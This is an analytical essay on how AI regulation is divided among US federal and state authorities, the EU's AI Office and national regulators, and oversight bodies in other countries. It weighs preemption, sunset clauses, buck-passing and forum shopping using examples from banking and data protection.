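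The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. In return, it would have made the main duties in the three state laws federal. OpenAI proposed something similar that week under the name "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The bill would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

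Having several enforcers protects against one that is captured or idle, but not against a weak rule, since it would bind all of them. The line between development and use is also hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests its model before release. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

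The three-year limit was a useful safeguard. If Congress could not agree on what to do next, the states would get their powers back.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same sponsors, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risks. States would keep their laws on other subjects, including child safety and their own purchases of AI. The narrower preemption persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

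The text of the bill leaves three problems:

- **No end date.** The section on state laws contains no sunset clause, so a deadlock in Congress would favour the federal rule indefinitely.
- **A gap at the start.** The section also has no delayed starting date, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases want state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.
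- **A gap in coverage.** The ban on state rules protects developers of every size, but only those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a federal safety plan. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in such spending could escape both the state and the federal duty.

The meaning of "new" duties is also unclear. A state could argue that a law it passed in 2025 is not new, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets. Only the commerce secretary could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop other federal officials from improvising, but none of them could step in if the secretary wrongly failed to act.

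Congress could also set a federal minimum, or floor, and let states keep stronger rules. With a 15-day federal reporting deadline, New York could then keep its 72-hour rule, whereas a federal maximum, or ceiling, would override it.

Mortgage lending offers some evidence about federal ceilings on state rules. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory loans. Lei Ding and three colleagues reported in 2012 that, in states with strong laws, some types of loans from the exempted banks became riskier than comparable loans from other lenders. This is only one case, and the exempted banks may have differed from other lenders in other ways, but it suggests that removing a state rule can do harm when the federal regulator is lenient.

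The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the national ones if it gets a federal waiver. Other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. This compromise means carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could give a similar role in AI to one state with the capacity to test AI systems. The arrangement still depends on national politics, since Congress voted in 2025 to revoke several of California's waivers.

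### Europe's division

The EU divides authority by subject. The Commission, through its AI Office, is solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with those models.

Suppose a Polish company sells a recruitment tool based on an American model, and the tool rejects qualified women. The Polish authority can investigate the tool, but the cause may lie in the model. If the authority cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This arrangement keeps expertise in one place but makes the national investigation depend on the AI Office's cooperation.

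Under the Digital Omnibus, a recent amendment to the AI Act, some providers now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, according to Schwab and colleagues. This removes a step, but national authorities no longer see those reports before the AI Office does.

Novelli and colleagues, writing before the amendment, preferred a hybrid for the EU, in which a Commission department would work with one or more separate agencies. For Germany, they suggested putting a team of AI specialists inside an existing regulator, such as the banking regulator. This would be quicker than creating a new agency, and the specialists would work alongside people who know the industry.

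Authority over AI products also overlaps in the EU. A national authority can restrict a dangerous product at once and must tell the others. If the Commission or another country objects within three months, the Commission decides. Otherwise, every member state has to take similar action. One alert authority can therefore protect the whole EU, while the right to object limits wrongful restrictions. General-purpose models have no equivalent process, so national authorities have a harder time correcting a mistake by the AI Office.

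Dividing authority by subject gives little protection when one body is missing. When a member state missed the deadline for naming its authority, neighbouring states could not simply take over that authority's work.

### Twenty middle powers

Most countries host no frontier developer, and their oversight is even more scattered. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 governance bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The rest included 53 ministries and departments, 33 industry regulators, 15 data protection authorities and some advisers. Nearly four in five of the 144 already existed before they were given work on AI.

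Most of the 144 bodies watch only their own industry or subject, so they do not all back one another up. South Korea's incident-reporting guidelines cover financial companies but not the developers of the models those companies use. A channel for reporting data breaches may miss an AI failure that exposes no personal data. Of 127 prohibitions on AI uses, abilities or results, 56 per cent do not specify how anyone would detect a violation.

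The study also found no body responsible for combining reports across companies and models. If the same fault caused minor failures in a bank, a hospital and a school, three regulators might each see only one small incident. Countries could fix this fairly cheaply by sending copies of all reports to one office, without giving that office any power over the regulators.

Older regulators have the advantage that companies already listen to them. A bank has good reason to follow its supervisor's guidance even if the guidance is not law. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory. Because the study codes only what documents require, it may understate how much control these bodies have in practice.

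Middle powers might also benefit from rules made elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules will protect people outside Europe. Some argue that a developer can write fuller documentation for Europe and sell the same model elsewhere with less. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive. Changes to training and built-in safeguards are more likely to carry over to other markets than reports are.

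### Polycentric governance

Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for a system with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent but take account of one another. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a federal version for AI in which people, governments, companies and advanced AI systems would check one another's power. Their argument is largely conceptual, as they acknowledge, so it gives little guidance on whether more centres would produce better decisions.

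In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues studied police in 80 American metropolitan areas and found that having many separate departments did not make patrols inefficient. Crime laboratories and radio communications, however, worked better with fewer, larger providers. AI testing resembles crime laboratory work because it needs scarce experts and expensive computers. Investigating complaints and suing developers are closer to patrol work. This favours having a few strong testing centres and many enforcers. However, the enforcers would then act on the testers' mistakes unless a second laboratory checked the important results.

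### Conflicting duties, buck-passing and forum shopping

**Conflicting duties.** Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. This happened to SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, it obeyed American orders to hand over data on international payments. In 2006 Belgium's privacy commission found that this had violated Belgian law. The EU and the United States needed an agreement to settle the matter.

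AI could produce a similar conflict. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order, an American developer would need an export licence to give the European Commission's testers the access they can demand. Governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance to license each other's official testers.

Dividing authority can lead to buck-passing, where a regulator does less because it expects another to act. Suppose stopping a violation is worth 10 points to each of two regulators, and each regulator that brings a case gives up 5 points. Either regulator alone would always act, but when there are two, each would prefer that the other did. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each independently acts half the time, so 25 per cent of the time neither does. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this objection to redundancy in 2004, warning that extra guards at a nuclear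 site could make each guard less careful.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International was registered in Luxembourg, run largely from London and active in dozens of countries, and no regulator oversaw all of it. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after discovering enormous fraud. A British inquiry concluded that the Bank of England had relied too much on Luxembourg's regulator. In 1992 an international committee of bank supervisors responded by requiring one authority to supervise each international bank as a whole. For AI, a law could name one regulator to lead an investigation and let the others take over if it had not acted within, say, 60 days.

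Companies may look for the most lenient regulator, a practice known as forum shopping. Marcelo Rezende found in 2014 that American banks that switched regulators got better ratings from their new regulators than similar banks that had not switched.

EU data protection law assigns most cross-border cases to the country where a company has its main European office, which for Meta and several other technology companies is Ireland. Irish officials proposed fining Meta's WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about their data. Other countries' authorities objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but a board of European authorities insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

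The other authorities corrected what they saw as Irish leniency, but slowly. The WhatsApp case took almost three years, which is longer than most AI models stay on the market. Companies also choose Ireland for its taxes and workforce, so their presence there does not prove that they were seeking a lenient regulator. A company gains much less by choosing where to put its headquarters if the law applies wherever it sells its model.
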